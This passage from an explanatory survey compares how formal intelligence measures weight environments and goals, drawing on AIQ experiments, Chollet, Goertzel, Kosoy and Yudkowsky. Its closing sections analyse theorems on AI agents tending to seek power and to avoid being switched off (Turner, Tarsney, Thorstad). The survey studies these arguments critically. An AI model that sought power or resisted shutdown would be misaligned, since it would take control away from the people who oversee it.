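*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a simplified, non-adaptive version of this proposal to compare 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department with a standard Q-learning program.

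Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine coloured cells. Two computer-controlled characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards behind. The subject could see all the cells but didn't know which character was which. To avoid giving people an advantage, the experimenters used neutral symbols instead of, say, a skull for Evil. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. The whole test had 350 steps, and the experimenters expected a person to finish it in about 20 minutes.

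Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, with standard deviations of 0.122 and 0.150. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). The 95% confidence interval for Q-learning's lead, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about −0.05 to 0.09, so the experiment could not establish which did better. Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, with correlations between complexity and reward of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people.

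Conditions mostly favoured the program. The experimenters had tried 400 combinations of its two main settings, running 1,000 sessions for each. The program also started afresh in every environment, whereas people carried over habits and expectations from one to the next.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts a similar earlier result. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs that got roughly human results on ordinary IQ tests.

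They suspected that the distribution of environments was the cause, because simplicity weights favour very simple patterns and leave little room for rich interaction. They called for distributions that give more weight to social skills and to building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness similarly thought that simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

The experiment is weak evidence against simplicity weights, though. It used one environment of each size from three to nine cells, so large environments counted as much as small ones. It also excluded any environment in which Good and Evil react to the subject, which alone could have removed much of the human advantage.

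### Telling the causes of a rank change apart

Sampling noise is the easiest cause to check because it shrinks as the sample grows. The program's lead of 0.022 over the people could easily be noise, and a second group of 20 might have reversed it. A larger sample of environments would not have removed MC-AIXI's disadvantage in short trials. The time limit changed its rank, since the agents faced the same distribution of environments and only the number of cycles differed.

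Vadinský's result with different numbers of actions is harder to interpret. A tape with 20 symbols instead of 5 produces different environments, which in effect changes the weights. But agents also take longer to learn when they have more actions to try, and the agents' settings came from the five-symbol version. To find out whether the weights caused the result, a tester could retune each agent on each version and lengthen the trials until the scores stopped rising.

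A cleaner method is to save each agent's results for every environment and recalculate the totals with different weights. Any change in the ranking must then come from the weights, as in the example where an agent's score fell from 48 to 44, putting it behind an agent with 45.

### Later systems

These experiments tested agents of their time, so their scores don't show how the strongest systems of 2026 would perform. The most recent published AIQ experiment appears to be in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024), which compared Q-learning with two methods that train neural networks by trial and error, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely after short training. The two newer methods started lower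 than Q-learning, and Proximal Policy Optimisation learned faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient. Here too, the time limit strongly affects which agent looks better.

There seems to be no published AIQ score for a large language model. Cost is one likely obstacle, since 10,000 environments with 100,000 cycles each require a billion decisions. At a tenth of a cent per decision, testing a single configuration would cost a million dollars. Trials of 1,000 cycles would reduce that to $10,000 but would favour agents that learn quickly over agents that end up performing best.

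## Weights taken from the real world or from the evaluator's purposes

The owner of a household robot wants it to do well in situations that are likely to arise, especially those that matter to her. She cares little about how it would do in randomly generated programs. Proposals for more realistic weights often combine a situation's likelihood and importance in a single number.

### Environments that contain other agents

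Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) argue in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that, for most reference machines, simplicity weights give social interaction a total weight close to zero, because randomly generated environments hardly ever contain other agents. They compare using such weights to designing an intelligence test for Mars. They also cite an experiment in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social problems. A test without social problems would therefore give the two groups similar scores.

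An evaluator could copy human surroundings by hand, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object that the resulting measure would be tied to humans and useless for agents far beyond human level. Counting the creatures that actually live on Earth wouldn't help either, since many species outnumber people although their individual members adapt poorly. They therefore give every agent the same body and let an artificial form of selection determine which kinds of behaviour become common:

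1. Draw an environment using simplicity weights.
2. Add a fixed number of agents, each drawn independently, also using simplicity weights.
3. Let the agents interact. At each step, agents with low average rewards are more likely to die, and newly drawn agents replace the dead.
4. Occasionally replace the environment but keep the agents, so that they can't specialise in it.

One suggested probability of dying at each step is δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where R is the agent's average reward, between −1 and 1. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with an average reward of 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one with an average of 0 has a 6% chance. If those averages hold for 50 steps, the first agent has about a 60% chance of surviving and the second about a 5% chance. Capable agents therefore become more common over time. The weight of a social environment is the simplicity weight of the environment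 itself, multiplied by the current probability of each agent in it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the resulting distribution the Darwin-Wallace distribution.

The distribution is more social than the universal prior, but it doesn't estimate how often anything happens on Earth. The evaluator has to choose two reference machines, the number of agents, the number of steps, the death rule and the rate at which environments change. They also decide whether agents compete for limited rewards or can share them, which affects whether rivals or collaborators survive. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that these choices give infinitely many definitions of intelligence and that nobody can compute the distribution exactly. They add that some reference machine could, in theory, give approximately the same weights directly. But finding that machine would take about as much work as defining the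 distribution.

As a practical substitute, they suggest a series of tests in which the agents that do best in one round become the ones that others are tested with in the next. They acknowledge that a highly intelligent agent can lose to a less intelligent one in an early round and rely on later rounds to readmit it.

### Games as a sample of human problems

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, restrict the environments to games, so human interests determine which kinds of environment qualify. The tester samples games from a game description language, a notation for rules that a program can turn into a playable game. Simpler games, meaning those with short descriptions and short running times, get more weight.

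The choice of language strongly affects the weights. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of the Stanford General Game Playing Competition but only six lines in Ludi, a more specialised language for board games. A third language can describe only games similar to Pac-Man, so it gives chess a weight of zero. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge these biases and suggest running several competitions with different languages.

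They also count a fixed opponent's program as part of the game's description. If a strong chess opponent takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a weak one, chess against the strong opponent gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. Skilled opponents then hardly affect the score, which is the fault Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to correct. Schaul and colleagues propose a separate rating for games between the agents under test. Strong opponents then affect the rating, but an agent's rating also depends on which other agents take part.

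Most randomly generated games will be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues reply that every agent will fail the impossible games and every minimally intelligent agent will learn the trivial ones, so the ranking will depend on the interesting games. This argument works for games on which all agents tie, but it is less convincing for trivial games in general, because Legg and Hutter's basic learner does worse than a random agent at simply alternating between two actions.

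Schaul and colleagues recommend games partly because they are cheap, quick and fun, and because the games industry has money. These are good reasons to test agents with games, but they aren't evidence that an agent will face similar problems outside the test.

### Updating the universal prior on a model of our world

Vanessa Kosoy's forum post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* starts from the universal prior and adds knowledge about the actual world, which the evaluator supplies as a tentative model of how the world works. In the simplest version, the world follows this model up to a certain time, and the universal prior, updated on that history, predicts what happens next. A longer period represents more evidence for the model. Other versions need only a list of possible changes, or rules of change without a starting point. Goals can refer to anything in the model, such as the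 temperature of a room rather than the reading on the agent's thermometer.

Taking weights from the real world suits an evaluator who knows more about the world than the agent does. One objection is that learning about the world is the agent's job. But the evaluator can use her knowledge to decide how much each goal counts without telling the agent what she knows.

In a comment on the post, Kosoy claims that the choice of reference machine also matters less. More complex models are fitted by longer programs, and the machine's influence supposedly vanishes among very long programs. Kosoy gives no proof, and the claim is only partly right.

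Updating helps when past observations can distinguish between hypotheses. Suppose one reference machine assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 that stoves heat pans rather than cool them, and another assigns the same odds that stoves cool pans. If each observation is ten times as likely under the heating hypothesis, then after ten observations both machines assign odds of at least ten million to one in favour of heating.

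Two hypotheses can fit all past observations equally well and differ only in what happens when a robot first opens an oven. On one machine, the harmless hypothesis might take 1,000,000 bits to describe and the disastrous one 1,000,010, so the harmless one would get 1,024 times as much weight. If another machine swaps the two lengths, the disastrous one gets 1,024 times as much weight instead, and no past observation can change either ratio.

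Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors work the same way, because their threatening environment fits every observation until the agent disobeys. Updating the prior therefore reduces the reference machine's influence on questions that past data bear on, but it may not do so for actions that nobody has tried, which a new agent may well take. Kosoy recommends combining the most detailed model available with the simplest reference machine. This is sensible, but the evaluator still has to choose a machine.

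### Goertzel's weights for environments and goals

Goertzel wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which are general in some ways and specialised in others. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, had already looked for a definition that avoided both excessive mathematical generality and excessive resemblance to humans. His pragmatic general intelligence has one set of weights for environments and another for goals:

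Π(A) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(A, μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the probability of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. The full formula also includes each goal's natural time-scale.

In this formula from *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, γ depends on the environment, so an evaluator can give keeping warm a large weight in the Arctic and a small one in the Sahara. The paper calls γ a weight but also describes goals as drawn from it, so it is unclear whether γ represents importance or likelihood. If an owner uses γ for likelihood, the formula has no term for how much she cares about each goal.

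#### Dividing by computing resources

Goertzel's measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides performance on each goal by the computing resources the agent used. Schaul and colleagues consider this seriously flawed because it rewards "hyperactive" agents that act very fast and at random. Suppose a careful agent performs at 0.8 using 1,000 units of computation, while a random one performs at 0.1 using 10. The careful agent scores 0.0008 and the random agent scores 0.01, which is 12.5 times as high.

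Dividing performance by the resources used also changes the balance between goals. An agent that performs at 0.5 on an easy goal using one unit of resources scores 0.5. If it performs at 0.9 on a hard goal using 1,000 units, it scores only 0.0009, even though both goals have the same nominal weight. Another agent may divide its effort differently and so face different effective weights. Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same time budget and let it choose when to stop learning and start the scored phase. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* also suggests treating low resource use as a separate objective.

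#### Measuring breadth

Goertzel measures an agent's generality separately from its overall ability. He multiplies the agent's resource-adjusted performance in each situation by the situation's weight, finds each situation's share of the total, and calculates the entropy of these shares. Entropy is zero when the whole total comes from one situation and highest when the shares are equal.

If four situations have equal weight and use equal resources, an agent that performs at 1 in one situation and 0 in the others has a breadth of 0 bits. An agent that performs at 0.1 in all four has a breadth of 2 bits, the maximum, although its average performance is lower. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* describes breadth as largely independent of ability, so this result is intended.

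Unequal weights can produce stranger results. Suppose one situation has a weight of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each.

| Agent | Performance in the main situation | Performance in each of the others | Breadth in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Nearly fails the main situation | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.00 |

The second agent gets the maximum breadth because its poor performance in the main situation exactly cancels that situation's large weight. An evaluator who wants breadth to measure how even performance is would have to calculate it without the weights.

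### Chollet's values and the cost of learning

Weights that match the real world favour an agent whose designers have built in knowledge of that world. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objects that designers can buy skill in this way, or by adding training data, without making the agent more adaptable. A program that stores a huge number of situations and looks up the nearest one can master any game for which it has unlimited examples. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently an agent acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

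I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Each task has its own value for these terms:

- ω is the subjective value of solving the task.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- C is a course of training that gets the agent to that level, and p(C) is its probability. Courses that end in failure add nothing.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It measures how much of the shortest adequate solution is still missing, given the agent's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
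- P is the share of the solution already contained in the agent's initial state.
- E is the relevant new information the agent receives in training, relative to the length of the solution.

Suppose the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits. The agent starts with 100 of them, so P is 0.1, and training supplies another 400, so E is 0.4. If GD is also 0.4, the last fraction is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the designers build in 300 more bits and nothing else changes, the fraction falls to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers the fraction, but useful information that a slow learner needs to see four times is counted four times.

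These quantities depend on a reference machine because they use program lengths. But the formula compares the lengths directly instead of using them as exponents, so ten extra bits in a million-bit solution make very little difference unless P + E is close to zero. They can matter more in a solution of only 50 bits.

#### What the values do

Chollet uses ω to make skills comparable across tasks with different scoring scales and to state which tasks matter. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks relevant to people and zero to tasks irrelevant to human experience. The formula has no separate term for how often a task comes up. An evaluator who uses a plain average can account for this only through her list of tasks or through ω.

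The credit for efficient learning also changes how much each task counts. Suppose an owner values laundry and cooking equally, both tasks have a GD of 0.5, and θ is 1 for each. Robot X reliably learns both, but only after a lot of training, with P + E equal to 2. Robot Y reliably learns laundry with P + E equal to 0.5 and never learns to cook.

| Robot | Skill at laundry | Skill at cooking | Average skill | Chollet's score |
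|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Robot X is better for an owner who wants both jobs done, but robot Y ranks higher on learning efficiency. For X to overtake Y on Chollet's score, the owner would have to value cooking more than three times as highly as laundry. Both robots also need to be scored on the same list of tasks, because Y's score would rise to 1 if its average covered only the tasks it can solve.

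A task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0 adds nothing to the score, whatever its value. GD is 0 when the simplest program that performs perfectly in training also works afterwards. A robot's owner may care most that it folds the same ten shirts correctly every week, but the task doesn't count if it involves no novelty. This fits Chollet's aim of measuring adaptability rather than usefulness.

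*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) draws a related distinction between learning efficiency and intelligence. It measures learning efficiency as the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates, so a trained system that has stopped learning has zero current efficiency but not necessarily zero intelligence. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's idea by dividing the skill gained by the total data, energy, development and time used. Adding these together requires an exchange rate between, say, a kilowatt-hour and an hour of training, so the evaluator must choose another set of weights.

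### Trading likelihood against importance

Suppose a robot has a 0.1 chance of having to cook for guests on any given day, and its owner gives cooking an importance of 8. It has a 0.8 chance of having to vacuum, which the owner gives an importance of 1. Multiplying likelihood by importance gives both goals a weight of 0.8. Someone who sees only the weights can't tell that cooking is rare but important and vacuuming is common but minor.

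In online discussions of rationality, some people go further and argue that a change in an agent's prior can be offset by a change in its utility function. If the product of the two stays the same, the agent makes the same decisions. An observer who sees only those decisions therefore can't separate what the agent believes from what it wants.

The same is true of scores. A second evaluator might think cooking for guests has a probability of 0.8 and an importance of 1, and vacuuming has a probability of 0.1 and an importance of 8. She and the owner disagree about all four numbers, but they give every robot the same score.

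New evidence can lead the two evaluators to different weights. Suppose they study a year of records and agree that each job has a probability of 0.4. The owner's weights become 3.2 for cooking and 0.4 for vacuuming, and the other evaluator's become 0.4 and 3.2. A robot that performs at 0.9 in cooking and 0.3 in vacuuming scores 3.00 under the owner's weights and 1.32 under the other evaluator's. A robot that performs at 0.3 in cooking and 0.9 in vacuuming scores 1.32 and 3.00, so the two evaluators rank the robots in opposite orders.

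A difference in beliefs can still offset a difference in preferences after new evidence, but only if the product of probability and value is the same for both evaluators in every complete history of the world, not just for each goal. Evidence then multiplies a history's probability by the same factor for both evaluators, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. To meet this condition, the second evaluator would have to care less about each dinner in histories with many guests, simply because she had thought those histories more likely, so she couldn't value every dinner equally.

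So the argument is right about what decisions alone can reveal, but it doesn't show that an evaluator can ignore the difference between likelihood and importance. If she keeps the two numbers separate, she can estimate each from its own evidence and correct one without changing the other.

If someone proved that the universal prior gives every environment the right probability, that would settle the weights only for evaluators who already agreed on how much each goal matters.

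### Measuring everything by human standards

Legg and Hutter object to basing a general measure on particular agents. They argue that tests for comparing people of different ages fail when the agents differ profoundly in their senses, speed and surroundings.

Chollet replies that human intelligence is itself specialised, and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but bad at finding the longest one. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well but can barely solve four-dimensional ones. Chollet concludes that any measure needs a limited scope, that the value of one scope over another is subjective, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present.

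Humans are specialised, but a measure doesn't have to be centred on them, since one could also build a test around the problems an octopus faces. Chollet himself notes that people have often failed to recognise intelligence in animals and in other cultures, and that they don't regard octopus camouflage as intelligent because it is hard to relate to. Human-centred weights would build this bias into the score. A low score would show only that an octopus was bad at human tasks, not that it was bad at solving problems in general.

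A human-centred measure can also be narrower than its designers intended. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that benchmarks based on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Human standards also change. Schaul and colleagues point out that people once treated arithmetic, memory and chess as signs of intelligence but stopped once machines did better. If evaluators lower a task's weight whenever machines master it, a machine can outperform its predecessor at every task and still score lower.

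### Choosing weights that favour a particular agent

Rohrer warns in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that researchers may be tempted to promote benchmarks on which their own systems do well. Weights based on the evaluator's purposes make this easy, because the evaluator can defend almost any choice by claiming to care about the goals it favors. For example, a company whose robot does laundry well but can't handle a fire can report a high score by giving fires a tiny weight.

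Reporting likelihood and importance separately makes such choices easier to check. If the company justifies the tiny weight by claiming that fires are rare, anyone can compare its figure with fire statistics. If it claims that fires don't matter much, customers can decide whether they agree. Publishing the weights before the test prevents the company from adjusting them to fit the results.

Honest evaluators can get the weights wrong too. In Rohrer's example, a company that cares about safety judges itself by the number of reported injuries. The easiest way to get a perfect score is for nobody to do any work. The company also cares about staying in business, but its benchmark gives that goal a weight of zero. Rohrer therefore wants a benchmark to reflect its users' goals, and suggests that several useful benchmarks may serve researchers better than one that everybody accepts.

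### Scores for a declared purpose

The best defence of purpose-based weights is that a score doesn't have to be universal to be useful. A hotel laundry and a fire brigade can rank the same two robots in opposite orders and both be right, because they need different things done. Chollet similarly offers his own definition of intelligence as a practical guide for research, not as the one true account.

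This defence works only if the score is always reported with its purpose. A buyer with a similar flat can learn something useful from a score of 0.71 for "weekday housework in a two-bedroom flat", especially if the tester also publishes the probabilities and importance values used to calculate it. If an advertiser shortens this to "intelligence: 0.71", a fire brigade might reasonably assume that the score covers fires.

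## Weights based on the agent's own goals or on widely useful goals

A score based on a declared purpose can badly misjudge an agent that has a different goal, such as an excellent paperclip maker scored on making staples. Universal intelligence has a similar fault because it counts only rewards from the environment. An agent that understands an environment perfectly but ignores the reward to pursue its own goal can score no better than an agent that understands nothing.

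Knowledge alone doesn't raise this problem. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that excellent predictors tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, whereas agents that are excellent at steering events may aim for different outcomes. Gamez (2021) thinks the dependence on goals and rewards creates serious problems for universal measures, and proposes scoring accurate prediction instead. But the evaluator still has to decide which predictions count, and a good predictor may act poorly.

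### Scoring an agent by its own preferences

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* defines "optimisation power", which scores an agent by its own preferences. The evaluator finds the share of possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the agent scores 10 bits. Agents with different goals, such as making paperclips and making staples, can both score well.

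The share depends on how the evaluator counts outcomes, just as equal weights depend on how she counts goals. She also needs to know the agent's preferences. If she infers them from behaviour, she can make anything look highly intelligent. Suppose a rock could lie in any of a million places on a hillside. If she infers that its goal is to stay exactly where it is, it has hit a one-in-a-million target, or about 20 bits.

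One remedy is to give less credit for easy goals. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* subtracts a goal's "triviality", which depends on how easily random behaviour would reach that goal. The author says they do not yet know how to choose and justify one part of the formula.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy instead charges for the complexity of the goal. An agent with policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some prior ζ and some utility function U for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

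K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

"As well" refers to expected utility according to ζ and U. K is description length in bits, and ζ₀ is the universal prior. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀.

For any goal and prior, g is therefore the length of the shortest policy that does as well as the agent, minus the penalties for the goal and the prior. The definition uses the goal and prior that give the highest result, and this pair also serves as the best guess at what the agent wants and believes. In the examples below, the prior is ζ₀, so its penalty is zero.

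| Behaviour | Proposed goal | Shortest policy that does as well | Charge for the goal | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rock lies still | Stay still | 5 bits | 20 bits | None |
| A machine presses 1,000 buttons in an order taken from coin tosses | Press them in that order | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| A learner earns reward in unfamiliar places | Collect reward | 10,000 bits | 300 bits | 9,700 |

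The rock can't score well with any goal, because its policy takes only 5 bits and is itself one of the policies that do as well as the rock. The button machine has a complex policy, but a goal made to fit its behaviour is just as complex. In the discussion of the definition, a critic objected that any policy has a matching reward function of about the same length. Kosoy replied that this contrived function gives a g of about zero, so it matters only if no simpler goal gives a higher result.

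#### A gap in the charge for the prior

The penalty for the goal works as intended, but the penalty for the prior seems too small in some cases. Suppose the button machine's goal is to collect reward, which takes 50 bits to describe, and it has one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. This prior puts 99% probability on the machine getting full reward if it makes its 1,000 presses in order and no reward after any departure from that sequence. The remaining 1% is the universal prior. Keeping a hundredth of the universal prior limits the penalty to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

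If the machine gives enough weight to distant rewards, no policy that departs from those presses can do as well under this prior. Every policy that does as well therefore takes about 1,000 bits, and the meaningless habit gets a g of over 900. Kosoy meant the divergence to exclude dogmatic priors, and it is infinite for a prior that is completely certain, but it is small for one that is 99% certain.

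Counting the prior's full description length would close this gap, because the description of the threat has to include the 1,000 presses. But then no agent could score much above zero, because a short program can search for the best policy for any given goal and prior. Describing that policy therefore takes few more bits than describing the goal and the prior. Kosoy raised this problem before settling on the divergence.

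#### The price of computation

Such a search may take an extremely long time, and another version of Kosoy's measure accounts for this. It adds the length of the program to the time and memory needed to run the policy and to prepare it, where preparation roughly corresponds to training. The measure uses the logarithms of the times, as Hernández-Orallo's formula for difficulty does, but someone still has to choose how much weight to give each resource.

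The number of bits added for each doubling of running time can reverse a ranking. Suppose matching agent P requires a 300-bit program that runs for 2⁶⁰ steps, and matching agent Q requires a 400-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps. Each agent's goal subtracts 200 bits from its score. If each doubling adds 1 bit, P scores 300 + 60 − 200 = 160 and Q scores 220. If each doubling adds 10 bits, P scores 700 and Q scores 400.

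The choice of reference machine matters less than for universal intelligence, because it can change g by only a limited number of bits. But that limit may be thousands of bits, enough to reverse the ranking of P and Q. Only infinite scores are the same on every machine, and no agent that a computer can run has an infinite score.

#### What the score leaves out

Kosoy's measure has no goal importance function. It uses only the goal and prior that give the agent its highest score after subtracting a penalty for their complexity. A program that can only play chess may therefore outscore a household robot that is fairly good at a hundred chores, unless some simple goal covers all the chores. An evaluator who cares about breadth has to measure it separately.

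The best-fitting goal may also not be unique, since, as a critic pointed out, different utility functions can make the same policy optimal. Kosoy had conjectured that any two pairs of goal and prior that fit a sufficiently intelligent agent would recommend nearly equivalent behaviour. Kosoy later thought the formal statement was probably false, but that a modified version might work.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure of goal-directedness for either a known utility function or a class of candidate functions. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the goal when the function is known, but when she uses a class, the result depends on which functions she includes.

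### Scoring what helps with almost any goal

To avoid guessing an agent's final goal, the blog post with the example of judging a paperclip maker by its staples proposes judging agents by how reliably they achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a powerful paperclip maker and a powerful staple maker would both want to harness the energy of stars. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent with a good strategy but bad luck still gets credit.

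The post calls this a rough definition. It gives no formula for the score and no goal importance function, so it neither sets nor justifies the weight of, for example, energy relative to knowledge.

The post treats the agent's own goal as whatever can vary without changing its intelligence. Suppose an agent at "start" can move to "left" or "right" and must then stay there. It can value "left" and "right" at any level, such as 3 and 5, but it must value "start" at the higher of the two, 5. The values of "left" and "right" therefore count as its goal. Separating goals from competence is harder in agents that move in cycles, and according to the post, a mouse's brain probably doesn't directly encode a utility function.

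The proposal favors some goals over others. According to the post, an agent that wants to die as fast as possible would score badly, and an impatient agent would neglect to gather energy. Either might pursue its own goal perfectly, so the original problem still arises for agents with unusual goals.

One critic objected that instrumental goals only matter in games with further turns, while an agent can also show intelligence in a single turn. For example, stored energy doesn't help an agent that only has to answer one mathematics question. The proposer replied that games with many turns matter more, and that scoring answers for accuracy would make a system that gives wrong answers on purpose look unintelligent. This reply is fair, but the proposal still has no way to score a single answer.

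Another commenter suggested counting how many different goals an agent could successfully pursue. The proposer asked whether a paperclip maximiser could pursue a world without many paperclips. It could if someone replaced its goal without changing the rest of it, but not every agent has a goal that can be separated in this way. The commenter answered that training could give the agent the new goal. The score would then measure how well the agent learns from that training as well as what it can already do.

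### Usefulness needs weights of its own

An instrumental goal is useful for something, so its weight depends on the weights of the final goals it serves. If p(f) is the weight of final goal f, the natural formula is

usefulness(i) = Σ p(f) × benefit of i for f

Suppose energy has a benefit of 0.6 for making paperclips, 0.6 for making staples and 0.1 for proving theorems, while computing time has benefits of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the same three goals. Agent X's performance is 0.9 at getting energy and 0.3 at getting computing time, and agent Y's is 0.3 and 0.9.

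| Final goals, equally weighted | Weight of energy | Weight of computing time | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, staples, theorems | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Metal goods, theorems | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Merging paperclips and staples into "metal goods" puts Y ahead, so weighting goals by usefulness still raises the problem of how to count goals. If energy helped more with every final goal, it would get the larger weight under any p, but most resources help some goals more than others.

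Definitions of convergence often include such weights implicitly. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* calls a strategy convergent if it is likely to be best for most "compactly describable goals". Counting only goals with short descriptions favours simple goals, and it requires a language in which to measure the length of the descriptions.

### Power averaged over reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Its agents move between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a reward. To measure a state's power, Turner and colleagues find the most reward an agent starting there could get under each reward function, then average over a probability distribution of reward functions. They leave out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and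 rescale the total so it stays finite for very patient agents.

If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent stays switched off forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to another state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If the agent can visit the other state but not stay there, the power is 7/12 for a very patient agent.

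A different distribution can reverse this order. Turner and colleagues note that if the only possible reward function rewards being switched off, the off state has the most power. An evaluator who calls an agent intelligent because it gains power therefore relies on a distribution over goals, just as she would if she weighted the goals directly.

#### What survives a change of distribution

Turner and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on the distribution. Suppose an agent can switch off or choose between two other final states, and the three states have rewards of 5, 2 and 1 in some order. Of the six possible orders, switching off is best in two and staying on in four. Any other three distinct rewards give the same result, and with ties, staying on is still better than switching off at least as often as it is worse.

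Their theorems extend this to distributions. If one state's options include a copy of another's, with only the names of the states changed, then for any bounded distribution, the state with more options is favoured at least as often as the other across all possible reassignments of the rewards. This counts every reassignment equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If there is a 90% chance that designers reward only switching off, the four-to-two vote is a poor guide to the agent's goal.

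Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers agents whose utilities are drawn at random from any distribution that treats outcomes symmetrically, rules out no range of utilities and gives zero probability to total indifference. If one option offers everything another offers and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger option also allows an improvement on the other's offerings in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

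These conditions are hard to meet because most real choices close off some possibilities. Tarsney also tries ignoring which outcome is which, so that a larger menu counts as more powerful even if it contains different things. In one of his examples, option A gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Option B lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. B has the larger menu because it contains A's lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus a second lottery. Yet the agent does better with A if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and with B if it prefers outcome 2, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to choose either.

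Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal ranks every pair of options. He thinks convergence predicts more about agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Convergence is much less useful for comparing household robots.

#### Adding states, and having other scruples

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that Turner and colleagues' results depend heavily on which states are listed. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, their theorem implies that most reassignments of rewards favour entering it. With evenly spread rewards, a Dreamland of 99 states has a power of 0.99, while a choice between two states outside it has a power of 2/3.

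One reply is that a sensible agent might regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. An evaluator who merges similar states has already judged which differences matter to the agent.

He also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. An intelligence score based on acquired resources would rank a thief above an equally able person who won't steal.

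#### Gaining power isn't always competent

Even an agent without scruples may do better by passing up power. In an example by Turner and colleagues, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second route is best for two-thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour for them. Power averages how much reward an agent could get, so it can be high even if most agents have no use for the extra options. An evaluator who gives credit for power would therefore favor a detour that is pointless for most goals.

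The definition also assumes the agent uses its options as well as possible. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second kind of power that depends on the policy the agent would actually follow.

They illustrate this with two rooms. The left room leads to two final states, both easy to reach. The right room leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomical number of options. With evenly spread rewards, a novice who can't find those actions has a power of 2/3 in the left room and 1/2 in the right, while an expert has 2/3 and 3/4. The novice therefore has more power in the left room and the expert has more in the right, so an evaluator must know an agent's skill to tell which room should earn it more credit.

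## Ranking agents without choosing one set of weights

An evaluator who can't defend a single set of weights can still rank B above D in the opening example, because B dominates D. But dominance settles few comparisons, and over all computable environments it settles none. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that rank more pairs of agents without fixing a weight for every goal. Some allow many sets of weights at once, some replace the weighted sum, and one keeps the sum but changes the kind of number it produces.

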